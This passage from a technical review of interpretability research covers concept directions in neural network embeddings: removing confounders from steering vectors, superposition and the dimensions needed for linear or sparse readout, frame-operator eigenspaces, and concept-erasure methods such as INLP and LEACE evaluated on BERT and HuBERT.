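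ICON also needed less data than partial R², a standard measure of what one concept explains beyond the others. In a simulation, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 examples, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to do as well. ICON needs fewer examples because it assumes that shared variance belongs to the strongest concept. If a network used two correlated concepts about equally, this assumption could lead ICON to attribute too much variance to one of them.

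A confounder can sometimes be removed without labelling it. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) look for directions along which one concept's examples vary much more than those of other concepts, counting distance from the overall mean as part of the variation. They project the concept's mean difference onto these directions and steer with the result. To test this, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The uncorrected direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected direction had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543. Using topic labels to subtract the topic direction gave an only slightly higher score of 0.583.

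This works because examples of the other concepts also vary by topic, which shows that topic is not part of the target concept. If a confounder appears only with the target concept, the projection will not remove it.

### Concepts that are related in meaning

For concepts such as "timestamp" and "white box", any overlap between their directions is plausibly an accident of the data. It is harder to say what the angle should be between "beard" and "mustache", or between "tiger" and "animal". Every tiger is an animal, so the partial effect of "tiger" with "animal" held fixed is the difference between tigers and other animals. This difference is sensible to estimate and close to the refinement in Park and colleagues' account of hierarchies, but it leaves out part of what people mean by "tiger", so adding it to the embedding of a car would not turn the car into a tiger.

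Overlap between the directions of related concepts may also reflect something the model has learned. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared language models with a survey in which people rated 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. They computed a direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites. When people rated the words similarly on two scales, the directions for those scales had a high cosine similarity. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in a small Llama model and more than 33% in a large one. If the directions were orthogonal, three dimensions would account for about 9%.

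When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word's embedding towards "beautiful", the models' ratings of the word on other scales also changed, roughly in line with the cosines between the directions. This is limited evidence that the models store these concepts as overlapping. If the ten pairs of opposites used for "beautiful" also differed in softness, the estimated direction would contain some softness, and adding it would make words softer even in a model that represents the two separately. The agreement with the human ratings has the same weakness, since the words in the pairs carry the associations that the survey measured.

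The word-compression networks of Prieto and colleagues avoid this problem because their representation vectors are the networks' own weights, which don't have to be estimated. The vectors for words that tend to appear together, such as "December" and "Christmas", still overlap. Weight decay, a common training method that favours small weights, encourages this overlap. A network that gives each of m words a vector of length about 1 needs a total squared weight of about m, while one that relies on the words' correlations can need only about d, the number of dimensions. Replacing these vectors with orthogonal ones would make the list of concepts tidier, but it would misdescribe the network.

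Forcing directions to be orthogonal can also weaken steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that directions for personality traits such as agreeableness and openness overlapped in a language model. Making them strictly orthogonal reduced the dependence between traits but made steering substantially less effective. According to the paper, this happened because some traits rely on shared structure that is necessary for coherent text.

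Chen and colleagues had already acknowledged that complete decorrelation might be too strong for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggested grouping concepts into broad topics, allowing overlap within each topic, and requiring only that different topics occupy orthogonal subspaces.

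## How many concepts can share a space

A language model has to represent many thousands of names, topics and grammatical properties, but its embeddings often have only a few thousand dimensions. If each property has its own direction, many directions must overlap, however accurately they are estimated. The number of concepts that fit depends on how many are active in the same input and on how the network reads them.

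### Two concepts in one dimension

According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions arose in research on word vectors, and Chris Olah and colleagues developed it into the superposition hypothesis in 2020. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks that compress a list of m concept values, z, into d numbers and then try to reconstruct the list:

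$$x = Az, \qquad \hat z = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top x + \beta).$$

The columns of A are the representation vectors, and each is also the probe vector for its concept. ReLU, a standard step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts both A and the constants β. In the artificial inputs, each concept is absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1.

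*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* illustrates why this can work with two concepts in one dimension. Each concept is independently present with probability p and otherwise absent. Concept 1 has the representation vector 1 and concept 2 has −1, so the embedding is $z_1 - z_2$. It is positive when only concept 1 is present and negative when only concept 2 is. The ReLU therefore gives correct readings unless both concepts are present, when they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. If p is 0.01, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs, and the average squared error, added over both concepts, is 2p² = 0.0002. A network that stored only concept 1 and always output 0 for concept 2 would have an average error of p = 0.01, which is 50 times as large.

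Sparsity helps here only because the readout is nonlinear. The embedding responds equally strongly to both concepts, so the best linear readout explains half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are. A researcher who checked only the linear score could wrongly conclude that the network had barely stored the concepts.

### How much of a dimension each concept receives

The trained networks gave some concepts a dimension of their own, made others share, and dropped the rest. Concepts that shared often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, with different shapes at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that concept i receives as

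$$D_i = \frac{\lVert a_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j \langle \hat a_i, a_j\rangle^2},$$

where $\hat a_i$ is $a_i$ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes concept i itself. A concept orthogonal to all the others has a D of 1. In a triangle, each concept has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two, so D is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The value is 1/2 for an opposite pair, 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon, and the concepts in the trained networks clustered around these fractions. The D values of all the concepts never add up to more than d.

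In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues also work out the best way to divide dimensions among concepts in a simplified model. The most important concepts each get a whole dimension and the least important get none. Those in between share dimensions, but only if their values have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, and it is high for values that are usually zero and occasionally large. If a concept is nonzero with probability p, and is then equally likely to be 1 or −1, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing helps in this model only if the concept is active in less than a third of inputs.

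### How small the overlaps can be

With many more concepts than dimensions, random directions are almost as good as any. Suppose all m representation vectors have length 1. The matrix of their inner products, AᵀA, has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all d eigenvalues equal m/d. This minimum is m²/d. Subtracting the m diagonal entries and dividing by the number of ordered pairs shows that

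$$\text{average squared cosine} \;\ge\; \frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}.$$

For 100,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between directions is at least 0.0315, compared with 0.0316 for random directions. A careful arrangement could reduce the largest overlaps, but it could barely lower the typical one.

Cross-talk from all the active concepts adds up, so overlaps this small can matter when several concepts are active, though they would hardly matter with only one. For example, suppose a model has 100,000 concepts with values between −1 and 1, and at most 10 are active in any input. We want to read every concept's value to within 0.5, which is just enough to tell a concept with a value of 1 from an absent one.

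### Nonlinear recovery

Recovering the active concepts takes few dimensions if the readout can be any procedure. Garg and colleagues start from a classical result in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from a small number of measurements. The result is that some matrix A with d of order s log(m/s) allows exact recovery of every input with at most s active concepts. The recovery method picks the list of concept values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed embedding.

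Two sparse inputs can be confused only if A maps their difference to zero, and this difference has at most 2s nonzero entries. A random matrix roughly preserves the length of any given vector, and the chance that it fails shrinks exponentially as d grows. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose 2s concepts from m is of order s log(m/s). Once d is a large enough multiple of this, a random A probably preserves the lengths of all such differences roughly, so none of them maps to zero. Searching through every possible set of active concepts would then find the right input, but far too slowly. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the input's entries is fast and gives the same answer under a slightly stronger condition on A.

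In the example, s ln(m/s) is 10 × ln(10,000), or about 92. The required d is this number times a constant that the formula leaves out. *Emergent phases of superposition* notes that this recovery method fails sharply when d falls below roughly s log(m/s).

A single network layer cannot solve such a minimisation problem, because a typical layer applies only one linear map followed by a simple function such as ReLU. Vompa points out that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can carry out iterative recovery methods over several layers. A language model could therefore store concepts too densely for any linear probe to read.

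### Linear reading of every sparse input

Linear probes need more room. Garg and colleagues proved that d of order s² log m is enough for linear probes to read every sparse input, using a construction in which each representation vector is its own probe. Every entry of A is $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random. The inner product of two columns is then an average of d random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

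$$P\big(|\langle a_i,a_j\rangle| > \mu\big) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of concepts. The chance that any pair exceeds μ is therefore at most δ if d is (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)). Setting μ to ε/s keeps the total cross-talk from s active concepts below ε, so it is enough to have

$$d = \frac{2s^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2\ln m + \ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is 800 × 27.6, or about 22,100 dimensions. Here δ is the chance of drawing an unsuitable matrix, in which case one could discard it and draw another. A suitable matrix works for every sparse input.

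Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement can do much better. Linear reading of every sparse input requires d of order at least

$$\frac{s^2}{\log s}\,\log\frac{m}{s}.$$

Well-chosen probe vectors can cancel overlap between representation vectors, so proving that some of these vectors must overlap is not enough. The proof therefore uses the matrix BᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to concept j. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, at least one off-diagonal entry must be larger than ε/s.

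One such entry causes little error, since it takes s of them together to push a reading off by ε. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to every group of m/(4s + 1) concepts (2,439 in the example), and each group must contain a pair with large cross-talk. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are so many such pairs that some probe responds strongly to at least 2s other concepts. At least s of these responses have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly s concepts with same-sign responses gives an error larger than ε. The theorem applied to each group leaves its constant unspecified, so it does not give a minimum number of dimensions for the example.

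Adding a ReLU or a threshold to each probe doesn't change this growth. Garg and colleagues proved nearly the same lower bound for concepts that are either present or absent, where a probe only has to give higher readings when its concept is present. The lower bound applies when every sparse input has to be read correctly. The ReLU made all the difference in the example with two concepts in one dimension because that example tolerated errors on the rare inputs with both concepts.

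### Linear reading of most inputs

Vompa's bound allows rare failures. Fix a set of s active concepts and then draw all the directions at random. Each active concept is as likely to raise another concept's reading as to lower it, so much of the cross-talk cancels. Ten contributions with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ have a total standard deviation of about $3.2/\sqrt d$ instead of $10/\sqrt d$. The chance that the cross-talk on a given concept exceeds ε is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2s}$, and adding this up over m concepts gives

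$$d \ge \frac{2s}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

In the example this is 80 × 16.8, or about 1,350 dimensions, which is one sixteenth of the number from Garg's construction. A factor of 10 comes from replacing s² with s, and the remaining factor of 1.6 comes from the smaller logarithm.

Vompa checked the theory with simulated directions, using up to 4,096 concepts and 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per combination of settings. A version of the bound based on the normal distribution predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. The bound above is more conservative, so the real requirement is somewhat lower.

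| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Growth of d | Dimensions in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Every sparse input, exactly | s log(m/s) | 92 times a constant |
| Linear (Vompa) | 99% of draws, for a set fixed in advance | s log m | About 1,350 |
| Linear (Garg and colleagues) | Every sparse input | s² log m | About 22,100 |

In Vompa's bound, δ is the chance that a particular set of active concepts causes an error. There are about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 10 concepts out of 100,000, so a δ of 1% could leave more than 10⁴¹ sets that cause probe errors. These errors are harmless if the combinations of concepts in inputs are unrelated to the directions, but they become serious if the failing sets include important combinations or ones an adversary can find.

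Part of the gap between the two linear figures comes from the method of proof. Garg's construction limits each pair's cross-talk separately, as if all ten contributions could reach their maximum at once. Applying Vompa's tail bound to every set of ten concepts and every pattern of signs shows that about 9,900 dimensions are enough for all sparse inputs, so 22,100 are not necessary.

Both linear bounds depend much more on how many concepts are active than on how many the network stores. Doubling the number of stored concepts adds about 55 dimensions to Vompa's bound and 1,100 to Garg's, while doubling the number of active concepts doubles Vompa's bound and quadruples Garg's. The embeddings of SigLIP 2 Giant, with 1,536 dimensions, and Gemma-2B, with 2,048, would satisfy Vompa's bound in the example but fall far short of the two guarantees that hold for every input. They would also have little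 room for noise, because reserving half of the permitted error for it quadruples Vompa's bound to about 5,400 dimensions.

Vompa also assumes that the directions are independent of which concepts are active and how strongly. Training breaks this assumption because it learns the directions from data in which some concepts regularly occur together. If ten active concepts each have a cosine of 0.1 with an absent one, their cross-talk adds up to 1, and the absent concept appears to be fully present. With random directions and 1,350 dimensions, the typical cross-talk would be only 0.09.

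### Concepts that help to reconstruct each other

Overlap between concepts that occur together can also be useful. Prieto and colleagues studied this by training networks of the same design as Elhage's on real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common words such as prepositions. Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

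Without the ReLU, and with the average of each word's value subtracted, the reconstruction of word i is

$$\hat z_i = \lVert a_i\rVert^2 z_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle z_j.$$

Suppose the data vary along only d dimensions, because many words rise and fall together. A linear network can then reconstruct every input perfectly, so $\hat z_i = z_i$ and the cross-talk is

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle z_j = \big(1-\lVert a_i\rVert^2\big)\,z_i.$$

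The word's own vector is too short to give the full reading, and cross-talk from the other words supplies the rest. In the simplest case, two words always appear together and share one dimension, each with a vector of length 0.71. Each word contributes 0.5 to its own reading, and cross-talk from the other word adds 0.5, so both readings are 1.

Real text varies along more than d dimensions, so some unhelpful cross-talk remains. The ReLU and a negative constant β can suppress it when a word is absent. Prieto and colleagues found both mechanisms in the same network, for example in words connected with the Beatles. On its own, "Beatles" produced a reading near zero. In real text, the reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance, because related words pushed the reading up. These related words improved the reading in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", and the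 negative constant kept the reading low when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

### Weight decay, tight bottlenecks and the circle of months

Weight decay and a tight bottleneck both favour this solution. Weight decay favours it because relying on correlations can reduce the total squared weight from about m to about d, which is a tenfold reduction with 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions. In a tight bottleneck, d is much smaller than m and the network cannot keep all the words apart. With 200 dimensions, the representation vectors formed clear clusters of related words, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

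In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues created 12 artificial concepts that tend to occur with their neighbours in a cycle. With fewer than 6 dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the concepts in a circle, as a linear network does. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative cross-talk. With 12 dimensions, each concept had its own direction, orthogonal to the others.

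The months behave similarly in the Wikipedia networks. "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", so the data's main directions of variation place the months in a circle. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months' representation vectors form the same circle, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with. No two months are orthogonal, but a linear readout still explains 98% of their variance. As the number of dimensions grows, the months become nearly orthogonal while other words, such as Roman numerals, still overlap in an ordered pattern, so words in the same network can share space in different ways. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout to reach that level.

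Circles can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They also trained one to state the compass direction from one American city to another. No pair of numbers or cities appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not explain how the networks arranged them. The number network still arranged its inputs in circles, and the city network arranged the cities as on a map. The city network needed these map coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 22% when the researchers removed them, but only to 93% when they removed everything else. A circle in a language model could therefore come from words that occur together or from a calculation. Checking whether neighbours on the circle also co-occur in the data can help to determine which.

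### Christmas in July

Relying on which concepts usually appear together makes unusual combinations harder to read. In the example of two words that always appear together, an input with only one of them gives a reading of 0.5 for both, so we can't tell from the embedding which word was present. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination that a model should be able to recover without the usual context.

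The Wikipedia networks handle such cases poorly. "Christmas" on its own gives a reading of only 0.2 instead of the correct 1, and words such as "December" and "Day" normally make up much of the difference. December's contribution to "Christmas" is positive, but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so "July" would probably lower the reading further. Prieto and colleagues report that the negative constant, which prevents false alarms in December passages, also weakens "Christmas" in unusual contexts. The problem is worse for rarer words such as "mbar", a unit of air pressure. The network depends so much on words such as "barometric" to reconstruct "mbar" that it cannot do so in an unfamiliar context.

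Uselis and colleagues began by requiring that readouts work on combinations absent from training. Orthogonal directions meet this requirement but use one dimension per concept. Correlated directions use fewer dimensions but assume that new data will resemble the training data. Training still produces correlated directions because it minimises the average error, and rare combinations such as "Christmas" with "July" add little to that average.

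The networks in these experiments only had to reproduce lists of words, and a large language model may benefit more from keeping Christmas and December apart. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and circle of months in a two-layer transformer trained to recall which words had appeared so far. But the low reading for "Christmas" comes from the simpler network, whose probe vectors must equal its representation vectors. Probes chosen separately might do better, although they could not read all 10,000 words perfectly in 1,000 dimensions.

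A word can also sit near related words even when the network can't read it accurately. Words with less than 30% of their variance explained still clustered by topic. A network can place a rare medical term near other medical terms because they appear in the same passages, yet store almost nothing that distinguishes it from them.

### Shared modes among 1,036 concepts

Concept directions also overlap extensively in large language models. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured directions for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, each paired with an opposite, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories expressing the concept and 1,000 matching stories expressing its opposite. The concept's direction was the difference between the mean embeddings of the two sets of stories.

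They then rescaled all the directions to length 1 and looked for the axes, or modes, along which these directions extend furthest. In the language model Qwen3-8B, four modes accounted for 50% of the total squared length of the 1,036 directions (the sum of the squared singular values). Six modes accounted for 64%, and 46 for 90%. If the directions were orthogonal, four modes would account for 0.4%, and reaching 90% would take 933. The summary figure of 10.3 "effective modes" implies a root-mean-square cosine of 0.31 between concepts, compared with about 0.016 for random directions in Qwen's 4,096 dimensions.

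Scherbakov and colleagues named the leading mode valence because it separates concepts such as collaboration and earning trust from those such as exploitation. The next five modes concern order, authenticity, ambition for influence and status, willingness to admit uncertainty, and tradition. The same six modes appeared in the same order in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.

The choice of concepts probably explains some of this overlap. A list drawn up for AI safety contains many near-synonyms, and most of its pairs have a good side and a bad side, so a large valence mode is unsurprising. The directions would presumably overlap less if the list included concepts such as "French", "Tuesday" and "triangle". The stories may also add to the overlap if their honest characters tend to be kind. As an outside check, Scherbakov and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between five-star and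 one-star product reviews. It had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of the concept directions, which nearly coincides with the valence mode. This is far above chance, but ordinary positive and negative sentiment still leaves most of the valence mode unexplained.

Even with this concentration, 46 dimensions may not be enough to tell the concepts apart, because the modes that carry the last 10% of the squared length may hold much of what distinguishes close neighbours. For example, the directions for warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference have a cosine of 0.94. Only 11% of the squared length of either direction is orthogonal to the other, so matched readouts for these two concepts would have nine times the noise variance of readouts for orthogonal ones. The difference between them is still real. When Scherbakov and colleagues estimated each direction twice, from separate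 halves of the stories, every concept was at least 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as estimation error would explain.

### Grouping concepts by eigenspace

*Spectral Superposition* describes how groups of concepts share dimensions using the frame operator, the matrix $F = AA^\top$, where the columns of $A$ are the concept vectors. The modes are the eigenvectors of $F$, and each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared lengths of the concept vectors' projections onto its eigenvector. A concept's spectral measure gives the fraction of its vector's squared length that lies in each eigenspace, which is the space spanned by the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue.

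Suppose "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. The frame operator has an eigenvalue of 1.5 for the plane and 2 for the axis. Each concept lies entirely within one eigenspace, so the three hand signs can interfere with one another but not with the sides of the coin. Elhage and colleagues defined the share of a dimension that each concept gets. For vectors of length 1, this share is 1 divided by the average eigenvalue of the eigenspaces the concept occupies. Each hand sign therefore gets 2/3 of a dimension and each side of the coin gets 1/2, and the five shares add up to the space's three dimensions.

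The main theorem applies when the shares add up to d. Every concept must then lie within a single eigenspace, and the concepts in each eigenspace must be spread evenly over it. A concept's share is its squared length divided by the average of its eigenvalues, weighted by its spectral measure. The proof compares this share with the squared length times the average of 1/eigenvalue, using the same weights. Summed over all concepts, this second quantity always equals the rank of A, which is d here. An average of reciprocals is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average, and the two are equal only if all the eigenvalues involved are the same. So the shares can add up to d only if no concept has weight on more than one eigenvalue.

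*Spectral Superposition* tests this on 3,200 training runs of Elhage's design, with 1,024 concepts in 16 to 512 dimensions. The shares added up to almost exactly d throughout. They fell slightly short when the concepts were very sparse, and in those cases a few concepts spread over several eigenspaces.

Eigenspaces can also group unrelated concepts. For example, two opposite pairs on orthogonal axes both have an eigenvalue of 2, so all four concepts fall in one eigenspace even though the pairs do not interfere with each other. We also cannot tell from the matrix A whether concepts share dimensions because they seldom occur together, like marine biology and abstract algebra, or because they are related, like weekdays. That requires data on when the concepts are active.

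The 1,036 directions from Qwen do not have the structure seen in the small networks. The leading mode carries 24% of the total squared length, so an average concept has about a quarter of its squared length there and the rest spread over many other modes. By Elhage's measure, a typical concept receives only about a hundredth of a dimension, yet Scherbakov and colleagues could distinguish every concept from its neighbours. The measure describes how crowded the directions are, and crowded directions can still be readable. These concepts are a small, deliberate selection, whereas the theorem concerns all the concepts that a network stores, which nobody can yet list for a language model.

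## How many dimensions one concept takes

The smallest number of dimensions that a concept can manage with depends on what its readouts have to do.

### The minimum when any combination can occur

Uselis and colleagues proved that the embedding dimension d must be at least m for linear readouts to identify the value of each of m concepts, whatever the values of the others. They also proved that this minimum does not depend on n, the number of values per concept.

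The proof counts regions. If each concept has two values, its readout divides the space with one flat boundary, and each of the 2^m combinations needs a region of its own. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations of three concepts. In general, m flat boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most

$$\binom{m}{0}+\binom{m}{1}+\dots+\binom{m}{d}$$

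regions, which is less than 2^m whenever d is smaller than m. Extra values cannot lower the requirement, because any two values of a concept already form a two-valued concept.

A concept with more values doesn't necessarily need more dimensions. Suppose small, medium and large objects lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and z is the position on that line. A classifier that scores the three sizes as −z − 0.5, 0 and z − 0.5, respectively, and picks the highest score identifies all three correctly.

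| Object | z | Score for "small" | Score for "medium" | Score for "large" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Medium | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Large | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

"Medium" has the highest score in the middle because its score stays constant while the other two fall below zero there. Similar scores work for any number of values on a line, so m concepts with one line each need only m dimensions. Putting many values on one line makes them harder to tell apart. If 100 values lie between −1 and 1, they are about 0.02 apart, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would make nearly a third of the readings wrong.

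The score for "medium" also means nothing by itself, since it is always 0. Uselis and colleagues therefore consider a stricter requirement, under which each score takes one fixed value when the concept has the matching value and another fixed value when it does not. A linear score cannot be high in the middle of a line and low at both ends, so three sizes now need a triangle. In general the requirement is

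$$d \ge 1 + m(n-1).$$

Each concept has n scores, exactly one of which is "on" at a time. The scores always add up to the same total, so any n − 1 of them determine the last. Together, m concepts therefore need m(n − 1) dimensions, plus one for the constant total they all share. The extra dimension isn't needed if the readouts can include constants, as they do in the table. An image encoder with 1,536 dimensions, such as SigLIP 2 Giant, could have room for 1,536 ten-valued concepts under the weaker requirement, but only 170 under the stricter one.

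The training objective affects how close a model gets to the minimum. Uselis and colleagues optimised embeddings and readouts together, without a network in between, for up to 10 concepts with up to 96 values each. The smallest d that gave 99% accuracy was close to m with cross-entropy, which compares a concept's scores with one another. It was often about 2m with binary cross-entropy, which treats every value as a separate yes-or-no question and so needs a flat boundary between each value and all the others. Any number of points on a circle can be separated this way, but points in the middle of a line can't, which probably explains the second dimension per concept. Forcing all embeddings to have length 1 added roughly one more dimension in total.

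These bounds don't rule out superposition, because they apply only to readouts that work for every combination of concepts, including all m at once. If at most s concepts are active at once, far fewer combinations occur, and counting regions in the same way rules out only spaces with fewer than s dimensions. The capacity bounds for sparse inputs are higher because they also limit the error of each reading. The number of dimensions needed also depends on what counts as a concept. Seven properties that combine freely need seven dimensions, but the seven days of the week can share a plane because they never occur together.

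### Ways of counting

A concept can take more dimensions than the minimum. To measure how many it takes in image encoders, Uselis and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each of the concept's values and counted the main axes needed to explain 95% of the variance among the averages. The size of a drawn shape, with six values, took one dimension, and its orientation followed a gentle curve in two. Vertical position, which had ten values in another dataset, took four. Ordered concepts never needed more than four dimensions and often needed at most two. Unordered concepts took more, possibly because a concept such as the kind of animal combines several simpler attributes. On a dataset of animal scenes, a given number of axes explained almost the same share of the variance in four families of encoders.

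A variance threshold can leave out a dimension that matters. If the averages for small, medium and large are at (−1, 0), (0, 0.3) and (1, 0), the first axis explains 97% of the variance. A 95% threshold therefore gives one dimension, and a 98% threshold gives two. The second axis explains only 3% of the variance, but it is the only one on which "medium" scores higher than both "small" and "large".

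The rank of a trained probe is another way to count a concept's dimensions. A probe that classifies n values has n weight vectors, but only the differences between its scores affect the answer, so the relevant rank is at most n − 1. The number of labels sets this limit, regardless of how the network represents the concept.

Repeated removal does not have this ceiling. In iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, the count is the number of probe directions that must be projected out before no probe works. Kumar and colleagues found that these projections mix concepts, and this mixing can inflate the count. In the example of red and round objects whose labels co-occur, the representation vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the linear discriminant for red is (1, 0.12). Projecting it out leaves one dimension that is almost pure roundness but still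 predicts redness correctly almost 80% of the time. A second round removes that dimension too, so nothing remains of roundness. The count is then two, although redness has a single representation vector.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, finds everything it has to remove in one step. Let W be the matrix that whitens the embeddings, and let $\Sigma_{xy}$ contain the covariances between the embedding and an indicator for each value of the concept. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the column space of $W\Sigma_{xy}$, the erased embedding is

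$$x' = (I-P)\,x, \qquad P = W^{-1}UU^\top W.$$

Reading P from right to left, LEACE whitens the embedding, picks out the part that varies with the labels, and undoes the whitening. It then subtracts the result from the original embedding. Because of the whitening, P is usually an oblique projection, which measures along one set of directions and subtracts along another. For a two-valued concept, the formula reduces to

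$$x' = x - \frac{\langle b, x\rangle}{\langle b, a\rangle}\,a,$$

where a is the group-mean direction and b is the linear discriminant. For "red", these are (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.12). After the subtraction, red and non-red objects have the same mean embedding, so no linear score differs between them on average. LEACE has removed one dimension, where INLP removed two. Some roundness survives in the other, but with collateral damage: a linear probe's accuracy on roundness falls from about 99% to 84%, because the group-mean direction for red leans towards round. If the labels did not co-occur, a would be (1, 0) and roundness would be unharmed.

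For a concept with n values, each with its own 0/1 indicator, the embedding's covariances with the indicators add up to zero, so LEACE removes at most n − 1 dimensions. If the concept has two values, LEACE removes exactly one dimension whenever the group means differ, so a count of one is not evidence about how the network represents the concept.

### Four measures of a concept subspace

When a subspace contains a concept, a probe may also be able to detect that concept outside it, and the subspace can contain other concepts too. Naowarat and colleagues therefore use four measures.

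- **Retention** is a linear probe's accuracy on the concept inside the subspace.
- **Leakage** is a probe's accuracy on the concept in what remains after erasing the subspace.
- **Purity** is a probe's error rate on another concept inside the subspace.
- **Interference** is a probe's error rate on the other concept after the erasure, which measures collateral damage.

A good concept subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues used separate data to estimate the subspace, train the probes and test them. Earlier work on erasure often used the same data for the first two steps.

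They compared five estimators. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis give the span of a set of probe vectors. Two others estimate representation vectors, one from the mean embedding of each value and the other from the covariance between embeddings and labels. The fifth is LEACE. They applied all five to short biographies embedded by the language model BERT, with labels for 2 genders and 28 professions, and to recordings embedded by the speech model HuBERT, with labels for 39 phones (speech sounds) and for the speaker. The table gives percentages for two of the estimators. The "ideal" rows show the target for each measure, which is either the whole embedding's score or the score from always guessing the most common value.

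| Concept and estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
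| Phones, logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| Phones, LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Phones, ideal | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
| Speaker, logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| Speaker, LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Speaker, ideal | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

LEACE did best overall. For all four concepts, it nearly matched the linear discriminant on retention and purity, and the covariance method on leakage and interference. This follows from the formula, because P applies the discriminant's probe vectors to the embedding and I − P deletes the same directions as the covariance method.

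### Different subspaces for the same concept

Both gender subspaces in the table have full retention, but erasing the one found by logistic regression removes little information about gender, and a new probe can still predict gender with 98.7% accuracy. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept may have several high-retention subspaces because the embedding holds redundant information.

Redundancy can arise even when the network stores gender only once, because a single representation vector can have many good probe vectors, and deleting one leaves the others. Suppose that gender adds the vector (1, 1), and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.3 in the second. The best probe relies mostly on the less noisy first coordinate and points along (1, 0.11). After projecting it out, another probe still predicts gender from the second coordinate with 93%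 accuracy. Subtracting along (1, 1) instead removes the whole difference between the means.

BERT's gender results are consistent with this. Erasure with LEACE, which subtracts along the group-mean direction, lowers accuracy to 58.6%, not far above the 53.5% from guessing. The group difference also seems to extend across much of the space, since probes predicted gender with 95.4% accuracy from the random directions used as a baseline for the 28 professions. Training BERT further to predict professions spread the profession concept even more widely. Random directions then predicted profession as accurately as the whole embedding (84.1%), and erasing the subspace found by logistic regression made no difference.

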